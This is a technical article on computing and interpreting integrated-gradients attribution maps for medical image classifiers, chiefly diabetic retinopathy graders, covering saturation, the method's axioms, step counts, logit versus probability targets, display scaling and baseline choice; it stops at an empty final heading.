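# Integrated gradients for medical image classifiers, and cleaning noisy attribution maps with clustering

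## Diagnostic image classifiers and pixel attribution

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a neural network's output among the parts of its input. For a medical image, it gives each pixel a positive or negative number for that pixel's contribution to the network's score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on several networks, including one that grades photographs of the retina. Developers of diagnostic software adopted it because a score alone gives a doctor nothing to check. In the resulting maps, the highlighted pixels are often scattered, with signs that flip from one pixel to the next, so developers smooth the maps, change the calculation, or cluster the pixels into regions that a person can inspect.

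A pixel's attribution is the share credited to it. The attributions of all the pixels in an image make up an attribution map, which software usually displays as a heatmap, a layer of colour over the image, with stronger colour where attributions are larger.

### A retinal photograph and its grades

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, caused when diabetes injures its small blood vessels. Screening programmes photograph the retina to look for lesions. Microaneurysms are tiny bulges in capillary walls that appear as red dots. Haemorrhages are leaked blood and appear as darker dots or larger blots. Hard exudates are yellowish deposits of fat and protein from leaking vessels. Soft exudates, or cotton-wool spots, are pale, blurred patches where nerve fibres have swollen.

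The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale is the most common grading system in clinical use. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives the scale's five grades as follows.

| Grade | Signs in the photograph |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No abnormality |
| 1, mild | Microaneurysms only |
| 2, moderate | Microaneurysms, dot or blot haemorrhages, hard or soft exudates, but no sign of a higher grade |
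| 3, severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, or veins with bead-like swellings in at least two quarters, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one |
| 4, proliferative | Growth of new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel of the eye |

Graders do not all define the grades in the same way. A screening study in Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, also allowed dot haemorrhages in the mild grade. Programmes commonly refer patients to a specialist from the moderate grade upwards, so a few very small spots can determine whether a patient is referred. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, uses the same threshold to define "referable" retinopathy.

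### From pixels to a probability

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score for each class. Biswas and colleagues built a typical one. They resized each photograph to 672 by 672 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is a list of about 1.35 million numbers, which they scaled to lie between −1 and 1. These numbers pass through MobileNet, a compact network pretrained to recognise everyday objects, and then through two further layers. The classifier returns five scores, one for each grade.

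Those raw scores are the logits. A logit can take any value, and only its size relative to the others matters for the prediction. To get probabilities, the last step of the network (the softmax) takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_j)

where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose the logits for one photograph, from grade 0 to grade 4, are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 0. The moderate grade then gets a probability of 56%. If the logit for the severe grade falls from 1 to −1 and the others stay the same, the probability of the moderate grade rises to 69%, though its own logit has not changed. A probability can therefore rise merely because the evidence for another class has weakened, which is why Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) worked with logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

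Producing an attribution map requires choosing which of these outputs to explain, and the choice is not always the logit of the predicted class. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) uses the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the runner-up. A map of that difference explains the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, so a lesion that raised both logits equally would not appear in it.

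None of these numbers measures how much a prediction should be trusted. On the largest test set that Biswas and colleagues used, their classifier graded only 596 of 3,762 mild cases correctly. Its average probability was 0.68 for the mild cases it graded correctly and 0.85 for those it got wrong.

### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel's value changes slightly while the other pixels stay fixed. If the gradient is 0.02, raising the pixel's value by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.002. If the gradient is negative, raising the pixel's value slightly lowers the logit.

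Gradients take little computation to obtain. Training a network already requires backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output backwards, to find how to adjust the network's weights. To make a map, one leaves the weights fixed and continues the same calculation back to the pixels. A single backward pass yields every pixel's gradient.

Simonyan and colleagues justified the use of these gradients by starting from a simpler model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image its score can be approximated by a weighted sum, with the gradients as the weights. For each pixel they took the largest absolute gradient among the three colour channels and displayed the result as a "saliency map".

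A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a pixel, whereas attribution concerns how much of the score the pixel contributes. In a weighted sum, a feature's gradient is its weight, so multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives its contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore treat the gradient times the pixel value as a reasonable starting point for deep networks. This works as long as the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum over the whole range from the pixel being absent to its actual value, which is often not the case.

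### Saturation

Take a function of only two pixels:

F = min(1, x1 + x2)

The output F grows with the sum of the pixel values until the sum reaches 1, and then stays constant. For the image x = (0.8, 0.6), the sum is 1.4, so F = 1. Lowering x1 to 0.79 reduces the sum to 1.39, but F is still 1, and small changes to x2 have no effect either. Both gradients are therefore zero, and they remain zero when multiplied by the pixel values, so a gradient map of this image would be blank.

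Yet the two pixels produced the entire output, since F would be 0 if both were zero. This is called saturation, meaning that the output no longer changes with a pixel that helped produce it.

Deleting each pixel in turn, which makes large changes instead of small ones, only partly solves the problem. Deleting x1 lowers F from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 0.4, and deleting x2 lowers it to 0.8, a loss of 0.2. The losses add up to 0.6, so the remaining 0.4 of the output is not attributed to either pixel. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which both inputs equal 1. Either input alone is enough to produce the full output, so deleting one changes nothing, and a deletion test would assign zero to both.

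The grading scale for retinopathy levels off in the same way. An eye with 30 haemorrhages in every quarter of the retina counts as severe, and it would still count as severe with 29. A classifier that had learned this rule well would have a nearly flat output around such an image, so the gradient at each haemorrhage would be close to zero in the photographs with the most disease.

The softmax adds another flat region. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 and shrinks as P approaches 1. On the largest test set, the classifier of Biswas and colleagues gave a median probability of 0.9957 for the proliferative cases it classified correctly. At that value the derivative is about 0.004, nearly sixty times smaller than the maximum. This is a second reason to explain the logit rather than the probability, although using the logit doesn't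 remove flat regions deeper in the network.

A saturated map is rarely blank. Some pixels always have a small nonzero gradient, and a heatmap scaled to its own largest value will show those pixels brightly. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that gradients tend to highlight irrelevant features for this reason. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, which represents the absence of the finding, to the real image. The sum therefore includes gradients from the part of the path where F is still rising, before it reaches the plateau.

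### Grad-CAM and the problem of small lesions

The best-known heatmaps in medical imaging come from a different method, Grad-CAM, which traces gradients back to a late layer of the network rather than to the pixels. A typical network turns the image into a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map in that layer to get one weight per map, adds the maps together with those weights, and sets negative values to zero. Software then stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image.

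Stopping there helps because late feature maps carry more information about the class than single pixels do. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) contrasts them with raw pixel gradients, which tend to be noisy. But late feature maps have lower resolution. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) computed Grad-CAM from a grid of 16 by 16 positions for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so each position covers a block of 196 pixels. A microaneurysm in a photograph of that size covers a few pixels at most, and the peak of the map did not fall on one in any of 49 photographs.

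A coarse map may be good enough for a large object, though Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan found in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) that it was sometimes too coarse to capture an object's shape even in everyday photographs. A coarse map is a poor fit for early retinopathy. The developers of NaIA-RD, a retinopathy screening tool, chose integrated gradients to highlight small lesions (*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They show the map only when the prediction is positive, citing earlier work in which heatmaps made human graders more accurate and more confident but also slower. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment in which grades and heatmaps together improved accuracy for patients with retinopathy but reduced it for patients without.

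### Clinical agreement and faithfulness

When a heatmap highlights a haemorrhage in a retinal image, a doctor may want to know whether an expert would mark the same region as a finding. Comparing the map with an expert's marks tests this clinical agreement. A developer or regulator may want to know whether the classifier actually used the region, which is a question of faithfulness. The expert's marks can't answer it because expertise in retinas doesn't include knowledge of how this particular network works.

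An attribution map can look right to a viewer without reflecting what the classifier learned, and the reverse can also happen. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a network that recognises everyday objects and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, recomputing the maps at each stage. For a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the integrated gradients map still traced the bird's outline after several blocks had been randomised. This would have satisfied a viewer who wanted to see the bird highlighted, but a map that looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything is poor evidence of what the network learned. The signs of the attributions did change almost at once, but a heatmap of absolute values hides signs. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an ordinary edge detector,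 which involves no trained network, produces pictures strikingly like those of some attribution methods. A haemorrhage is a dark blot with a visible edge, so a map that mostly follows edges will outline it regardless of the classifier.

An attribution map can also look wrong to a radiologist but be correct about the classifier. This happens when the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) gives the example of classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that rely on the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A map that highlights the tube shows that the classifier is likely to fail on untreated patients, and discarding the map or smoothing the tube away would remove that information.

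Researchers have seldom measured the quality of these explanations. The same review cites a survey of radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021, which found that 179 of 490 deep learning studies offered some form of explanation and one used a formal measure of its quality.

Many real maps are harder to judge than those of the bird or the chest drain. In most of the test photographs from one Indian eye clinic, Biswas and colleagues noticed spots that recurred in the same positions, probably from dust or smudges on the camera lens. Their integrated gradients maps highlighted these spots in every grade except mild. The highlights fail on clinical agreement, but they may still be faithful to the classifier. The network had trained on photographs from another collection, so it is unlikely to have learned that these particular spots predict a grade, but it may respond to a speck of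 dust much as it responds to a small lesion. Alternatively, the score may not depend on the spots at all, and the highlights may be an artefact of the attribution method. Distinguishing between these explanations requires painting out the spots, running the classifier again and checking whether the logit changes.

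## Calculating integrated gradients for a scan or photograph

### The path integral

The calculation needs a trained network with one chosen output F, the image x, and a baseline image x′ of the same size. For retinal photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline, though other baselines are possible and change the map. The method uses pictures along a straight line from the baseline to the image. The picture at position α is x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, these pictures are dimmed copies of the photograph that brighten as α grows.

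At every position on the line, the output has a gradient with respect to each pixel. The attribution of pixel i is the average of its gradients along the line, multiplied by the distance between its baseline value and its actual value:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The multiplication turns a rate into an amount of output. In a colour photograph, i runs over the red, green and blue values separately.

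In the earlier example, F = min(1, x1 + x2), both gradients are zero at the image (0.8, 0.6). On the path from the baseline (0, 0), the image at position α is (0.8α, 0.6α), and its pixels sum to 1.4α. Both gradients are 1 until that sum reaches 1, at α = 1/1.4 = 0.714, and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 0.714 for each pixel, and the attributions are 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.571 and 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.429. They add up to 1, the output for this image.

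### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justified this formula with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. They used axioms because they could find no experiment that distinguished faults in the attribution method from faults in the network or from the effects of altering the image.

**Sensitivity** has two parts. The first requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and their outputs also differ, that pixel receives a nonzero attribution. This rules out the blank map that saturation produces. But a photograph differs from a black image in almost every pixel, so this part of the axiom doesn't require any particular pixel to receive a nonzero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at the two-pixel image (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients credits x1 with the entire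 output and x2 with nothing, although setting x2 to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. So a zero attribution does not prove that the classifier could do without the pixel. Shapley-Shubik, a rival method from economics, gives each pixel half the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

The second part of sensitivity requires zero attribution for any pixel that the function does not depend on. This requirement rarely applies to photographs, because almost every pixel has at least a slight influence on a deep network's output.

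**Implementation invariance** means that two networks with the same output for every possible input have identical maps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that the attributions depend on the function, not on how it is coded. Gradients have this property because of the chain rule. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, can give different maps for equivalent networks because it replaces gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule fails. Two retinopathy classifiers that agree on every photograph in a test set may still have different maps if they disagree on the dimmed copies along the path.

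**Completeness** means that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). As α grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its change from x′ to x. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in output, and integrating each pixel's term separately gives that pixel's attribution, so the attributions add up to the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, so an attribution of 0.2 stands for 0.2 units of output. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the pixels. In the two-pixel example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would be just as complete as (0.571, 0.429).

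**Symmetry** requires two pixels to receive the same attribution if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always satisfies this. Shapley-Shubik, which averages over many paths, satisfies the same axioms, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Symmetry is also of little use for photographs, because two equally dark haemorrhages in different parts of the retina are not interchangeable inputs to a real network, so their attributions need not match.

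Integrated gradients also satisfies the linearity axiom, so the map of a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their maps.

None of the axioms concerns disease or requires neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions, so a map can satisfy all of them and still look like scattered dots.

### From the integral to a sum

Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a deep network. Software computes the gradient at m positions along the line and averages them:

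IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + α_k(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues place the positions at α_k = k/m, the right-hand end of each step. Another option is the midpoint of each step.

With five midpoint steps, the positions in the two-pixel example are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The first four lie before the plateau, so the average gradient is 4/5 = 0.8 instead of 0.714. The attributions are then 0.64 and 0.48, which sum to 1.12. With fifty steps, 36 positions lie before the plateau, so the average gradient is 0.72 and the attributions are 0.576 and 0.432, which sum to 1.008.

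Completeness requires the exact attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′), which can be calculated from two runs of the network without any integration. The completeness check compares this difference with the sum of the computed attributions. In this example, the sum is off by 12% with five steps and by 0.8% with fifty. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, and they recommend increasing the number of steps, m, when the check fails. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error equals the error of the numerical sum for the path as a whole.

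That total can be right while the individual pixels are wrong. Consider

F = min(0.5, x1) + max(0, x2 − 0.5)

at the image (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The first pixel does its work in the first half of the path and the second pixel in the second half, so the exact attributions are 0.5 and 0.5. A single step at α = 1 gives 0 and 1. The sum is exactly 1 and the check passes, yet the first pixel has lost all its credit.

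A second test, doubling the number of steps and checking whether the map changes, catches this. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) made both kinds of comparison for a related method, which divides the output among routes through the network. On 1,012 validation images, the completeness error was already below 1% of the output difference with 8 steps. The lists of top-ranked contributions from 64 steps overlapped with those from a 512-step reference by more than 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

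### Logit or probability

Sundararajan and colleagues defined F as a function with values between 0 and 1, that is, a probability. The flat regions of the softmax are a reason to use the logit instead, but logits have a weakness that Lerma and Lucas (2023) describe in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Adding the same amount to all five logits leaves the five probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from image to image. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every photograph but different logit maps, and training does not favour either network because it compares only probabilities with labels. A pixel that raises all the logits equally also gets a positive attribution in a logit map, although it has no effect on the diagnosis.

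Lerma and Lucas accept that the flat softmax harms methods such as Grad-CAM, which rely on the gradient at the image alone. They consider path methods less affected, since these collect gradients while the probability is still rising. That is correct for the exact integral, but a steep rise is hard to sample. Suppose a sigmoid function turns a classifier's single logit into a probability, and the logit rises evenly from −10 to 10 along the path. One gradient evaluation gives the correct total for the logit. The probability changes almost entirely near the middle of the path, so five midpoint steps give a total of 1.14 when the true change is 1.00.

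The experimental evidence favours logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) used classifiers with an implanted trigger, so the pixels responsible for the output were known. Integration-based methods did better when they explained logits. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) also uses the logit, to avoid saturation.

The difference between two logits, such as the predicted class's logit minus the next-highest one, avoids both problems. This seems the best default for a five-grade classifier, with the plain logit as second choice.

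Each poor choice can be detected from the maps. If logit maps for two different grades look almost the same, most of what they show is common to all the grades and does little to explain the diagnosis. If a probability map fails the completeness check but the logit map passes with the same number of steps, the softmax is the likely cause.

### Which class to explain

Most software explains the highest-scoring class, as Sundararajan and colleagues did. This suits a user who wants to know why the classifier gave its grade. When the classifier is wrong, a developer will also want a map for the correct grade and a map explaining the difference between the two grades' logits. Integrated gradients is linear, so subtracting one logit map from the other gives this difference map without running the method again.

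In screening, the exact grade matters less than whether to refer the patient. The probability that a patient needs a specialist is the sum of the probabilities for the moderate, severe and proliferative grades, so adding the attribution maps for these three probabilities gives the map for referral. This doesn't work with logits, because the sum of three logits is not the logit of "any of the three".

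A programming error can easily select the wrong class, for instance when one program numbers the grades by severity and another sorts them alphabetically. The resulting map will look plausible, and the completeness check won't catch the error because it uses the same wrong output on both sides. Comparing F(x) with the score the product displays for that grade will reveal it.

### How many steps

Published medical studies use anything from fewer than 20 steps to more than 100. *Influence of contrast and texture based image modifications* (You and Reyes, 2022) explains networks that label brain tissue in MRI slices, using steps of 1/16 as a compromise between accuracy, computing time and memory. The retinopathy tool described in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* uses 20 steps. *CausalFormer-HMC* (Jammal and Dahab, 2025) uses 50 for blood smears from patients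 with suspected leukaemia, and *Transfer Learning from One Cancer to Another via Deep Learning Domain Adaptation* (Cheung, Savine and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 for microscope images of tumours. *An analysis-ready and quality controlled resource for pediatric brain white-matter research* (Richie-Halford, Cieslak and colleagues, 2022) uses 128 for a network that rates the quality of brain scans.

| Work | Images | Steps | Gradient evaluations for 1,000 images |
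|---|---|---|---|
| You and Reyes | Brain MRI slices | 16 | 17,000 |
| *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* | Retinal photographs | 20 | 20,000 |
| Jammal and Dahab | Blood smears | 50 | 50,000 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Tumour tissue | 100 | 100,000 |
| Richie-Halford and colleagues | 3D diffusion MRI | 128 | 128,000 |

One gradient evaluation is one forward and one backward pass through the network. The number of evaluations grows with the number of steps, images and classes explained. The first row has 17 evaluations per image because the trapezoidal rule, which You and Reyes used, includes both ends of the path. Averaging over noisy copies of the image, a common way to smooth a map, multiplies the number of evaluations by the number of copies. Even so, the method takes far less computation than Shapley-Shubik, in which a single ordering of the pixels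 takes as many network runs as there are input values. A typical retinal photograph has more than a million.

A higher step count in the table does not necessarily mean a more accurate map, because networks need different numbers of steps. Twenty may be enough for a network whose output changes smoothly along the path, while 128 may be too few for one whose output changes abruptly. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear. A sensible procedure is to start at 50 steps, run the completeness check on a varied set of images, and double the count until the error is small and the map stops changing. A published map should include its completeness error, which is more informative than the number of steps.

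### Riemann or Gauss-Legendre

A Riemann sum gives equally spaced gradients equal weight. The trapezoidal rule includes both ends of the path at half weight. Gauss-Legendre quadrature uses uneven positions and weights to get more accuracy from each gradient evaluation. With n positions, it is exact for any polynomial up to degree 2n − 1, as *RBF-Solver* (2026) states in a different application. Five positions are therefore enough if the gradient along the path follows a polynomial of degree nine or lower.

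Many image networks don't behave like that. They consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it, so the gradient of a logit jumps as units switch on and off. The two-pixel function has one such jump, and the more elaborate rule gains little there:

| Sum | Gradient evaluations | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | – | 0.571 | 0.429 | 1.000 |
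| Riemann, right-hand ends | 5 | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.840 |
| Riemann, midpoints | 5 | 0.640 | 0.480 | 1.120 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 5 | 0.514 | 0.385 | 0.899 |
| Trapezoidal | 6 | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.980 |
| Riemann, midpoints | 50 | 0.576 | 0.432 | 1.008 |

The trapezoidal rule does best among the short sums partly because the plateau happens to begin at a favorable point. For the image (0.8, 0.4), the midpoint rule does better, with a total of 0.96 against 1.08 for the trapezoidal rule.

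For a gradient that changes smoothly, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of a left-hand sum. Each step contributes at most half the slope of the gradient at that point times the square of the step's length. With equal steps, doubling their number roughly halves the bound. Short steps help most where the gradient changes fastest, so the paper's method places more samples there. On smooth functions, the error of a midpoint sum shrinks faster as steps are added than that of a left-hand sum. Both need the same number of gradient evaluations, so there is little reason to prefer the left-hand sum.

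Software libraries differ in their defaults. Xplique's *integrated gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule, which its documentation describes as more accurate than a left-hand sum. Captum, a library for networks built in PyTorch, uses Gauss-Legendre with 50 steps and offers four Riemann-type alternatives, according to the reference page Captum's *Integrated Gradients*. The source code of Captum follows the formula closely:

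1. It looks up the positions α and the weights for the chosen rule.
2. It builds the picture at each position and stacks all of them into one batch.
3. It computes the gradient of the target output for the whole batch.
4. It multiplies the gradients by their weights and adds them up.
5. It multiplies the result by the image minus the baseline.

Captum returns the completeness error (its "convergence delta") only on request, and in units of the output, so the user must divide it by F(x) − F(x′) to get a percentage. The baseline defaults to zero, which is black for pixel values between 0 and 1 but mid-grey for values scaled to between −1 and 1, as in the classifier of Biswas and colleagues. Captum calculates attributions for whatever the model returns, whether logit or probability. Switching off the option to multiply by the inputs skips the final multiplication by x − x′, so the values no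 longer add up to the output difference.

Memory can become a limit before computing time does. Fifty copies of a 672 by 672 pixel photograph take up about 270 megabytes in ordinary 32-bit numbers, and the network's intermediate results need additional memory. Setting an internal batch size makes Captum process the copies in smaller groups without changing the mathematics.

### Colour channels and signs

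A colour pixel has three attributions, but a heatmap shows one value per pixel. Adding the three attributions preserves completeness. If the red, green and blue values of a pixel have attributions of 0.03, −0.02 and 0, the pixel as a whole raised the output by 0.01. Adding their absolute values gives 0.05, which measures the size of the attributions regardless of sign, but these sums no longer add up to the total change in output. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses either method, depending on the display. The signed sum is the better starting point, although a region where the channels cancel will look empty. Viewing the three channels separately reveals such a region.

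Some images have channels that don't represent colours. Richie-Halford and colleagues used scans that combine a reference image with three channels for the direction of nerve fibres: left to right, front to back and top to bottom. They kept a separate attribution map for each channel. In a scan that the network correctly passed, each directional map highlighted fibre bundles running in that direction, which a summed map would not have shown.

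The retinal photograph in the original paper shows why the sign of an attribution matters. Sundararajan and colleagues found negative attributions inside the lesions and positive ones around the edge, and concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Taking absolute values would make each lesion a solid bright spot, and setting negative values to zero would leave a ring. If the signed map were blurred, the positive and negative values might cancel and the lesion might disappear from the map.

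A negative attribution means the pixel lowered the chosen output relative to the baseline. It does not mean the tissue is healthy. In Richie-Halford and colleagues' work, the output is the probability that a scan passes quality control, so negative values count towards failing it. In a classifier with five grades, a pixel may lower the output for "moderate" because it raises the output for "severe".

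Readers also need a legend, since the colours have no fixed meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues show positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. Cheung and colleagues use red for positive and blue for negative, and Richie-Halford and colleagues do the reverse.

### Scaling the display

Jammal and Dahab rescaled each attribution map to run from 0 to 1. This uses the heatmap's full range of colours, but it makes a photograph in which the model's output barely changed look as striking as one with a strong response. If the attributions are signed, rescaling also hides where zero lies. For example, if they run from −0.02 to 0.08, a pixel with zero attribution is rescaled to 0.2 and appears faintly lit.

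One extreme pixel can have the opposite effect and make all the others look dark. You and Reyes avoided this by mapping the 5th and 95th percentiles of the attributions to −1 and 1. Those limits suit tissue that fills much of a brain slice, but they give the strongest colour to too many pixels for small retinal lesions to be visible. In a photograph of 672 by 672 pixels, the top 5% is about 22,600 pixels, and a microaneurysm of a few pixels will not stand out among them. Setting the upper limit at the 99.9th percentile reduces the number to about 450.

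For a signed map, colour limits at equal distances from zero keep the neutral colour at zero. Maps of different photographs need the same limits if readers will compare them. Printing the limits and F(x) − F(x′) beside each map shows whether the bright colours represent large or small attributions.

### Volumes and pathology slides

In a 3D scan, the formula applies to voxels, the small blocks that make up the volume, just as it does to pixels. Memory is a tighter constraint, and often only a few copies of the volume fit into a batch. A screen shows one slice at a time, but completeness holds for the whole volume. The attributions in a slice therefore add up only to that slice's share of the result, which may be small even if the slice looks bright. In one scan that the network wrongly passed, Richie-Halford and colleagues saw attributions outside the brain that were as strong as those in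 the major fibre bundles and that someone viewing only a central crop would have missed.

A segmentation network labels every pixel of its input, so it has no single score to explain. You and Reyes added up the probabilities of one tissue type over all the output pixels of a slice and explained that sum. Because integrated gradients is linear, the result equals the sum of the separate maps for all 82,944 output pixels, but takes only as much computation as one map. However, the combined map doesn't show which input pixel influenced the label at which place.

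Pathology slides are too large for ordinary pixel attributions, since a whole-slide image can have billions of pixels (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*). Pixel attributions are feasible for small images like the 224 by 224 pixel ones Cheung and colleagues used, where positive values appeared on dark, densely packed cell nuclei. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for entire slides. Software cuts the slide into patches, a first network turns each patch into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a second network combines the embeddings into one prediction for the slide.

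Integrated gradients can then start from the embeddings instead of the pixels. Summing the attributions across an embedding gives a single value for its patch. For a slide with 10,000 patches and 50 steps, pixel attributions would need 500,000 forward and backward passes through the first network. Starting from the embeddings takes 10,000 forward passes through the first network and 50 gradient evaluations of the much smaller second one. The resulting map shows which patches contributed to the prediction, but not which nuclei within them.

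Vu and colleagues also replace the output being explained with the squared distance between the slide's logits and those of a reference made of patches from the opposite class. The attributions add up to that distance, which is never negative. A positive value means that a patch moved the logits away from the reference, in any direction, so a user who wants to know whether the patch was evidence for a tumour still needs the map of the tumour logit.

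## Choosing the baseline image

An integrated gradients map explains the difference between two outputs, F(x) − F(x′), so interpreting it requires knowing the baseline x′. The same retinal photograph has different maps when the baseline is a black image and when it is a healthy retina, and both maps can satisfy every axiom. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, calls the baseline "not a benign implementation detail" because different baselines can lead to qualitatively different explanations.

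### A haemorrhage that changes sign

The formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so a pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline gets zero attribution, however strongly the classifier responds to it. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of zero. That level would be fatal, and a good model would predict a high risk from it, but with a baseline of zeros it would receive no attribution.

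The baseline can also reverse a sign. Suppose a pixel inside a haemorrhage has a brightness of 0.1, healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.6, and the classifier's output depends on this pixel as follows:

F = 2(0.6 − x)

The model outputs 1.0 for the haemorrhage and 0 for healthy tissue. Its gradient is −2 everywhere, so the attribution is −2 × (0.1 − x′), where x′ is the baseline value.

| Baseline | x′ | F(x′) | Attribution of the haemorrhage |
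|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Healthy tissue | 0.6 | 0 | +1.0 |
| White | 1.0 | −0.8 | +1.8 |

All four attributions are correct, since each equals 1.0 − F(x′). The pixel lowers the output compared with black, because it is slightly lighter than the darkest possible haemorrhage, and raises it compared with healthy tissue. A doctor who asks why the classifier suspects disease almost certainly has the comparison with healthy tissue in mind.

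If the lesions in the original paper's retinal photograph were dark, the black baseline alone could have produced the ring of positive attributions around them. The lesions themselves had negative attributions, and Sundararajan and colleagues concluded from this pattern that the network focuses on the boundary. Suppose a classifier's output is the brightness of the surrounding tissue (0.6) minus the brightness of the lesion (0.1). With a black baseline, the surrounding tissue gets an attribution of +0.6 and the lesion gets −0.1. With a baseline of healthy tissue everywhere, the lesion gets +0.5 and the surrounding tissue gets nothing.

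### Black and mid-grey

Black remains the usual choice. *MvBody* (2025), a network that predicts caesarean sections from 3D body scans and medical data, uses black images for the scans and vectors of zeros for the medical data, because both represent an absence of signal. For retinal photographs, a black baseline has the small advantage of giving no attribution to the dark border around the circular field of view.

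Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend a black baseline by arguing that people describe the content of an image relative to pixel values of zero, much as they describe a car's speed relative to the ground. A network's output for a black image is rarely zero, and they propose to treat that output as the starting point for the explanation. This is consistent with completeness, but the argument from zero fails when the software scales the pixels so that zero is not black. The argument also does not help with dark lesions, since in the table black has a higher disease score than the haemorrhage.

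A black image is also unlike anything in the training data. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes it as a statistical outlier for most pretrained networks, which makes explanations relative to it seem irrelevant.

A baseline of zero, which is mid-grey under some scalings, makes more sense for signals that swing above and below zero, such as EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used a zero baseline for a network that detects depression. In a retinal photograph, a mid-grey baseline gives dark haemorrhages and bright exudates nonzero attributions, but anything mid-grey gets zero. In the example, a faint haemorrhage with a brightness of 0.5 gets zero attribution even though it raises the output to 0.2.

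With any constant-colour baseline, integrated gradients assigns no attribution to pixels of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues considered avoiding this by giving each pixel the baseline value farthest from its actual value. However, the resulting baseline still contains a lot of information about the original image, so it represents missing information poorly.

### Blurred copies and random noise

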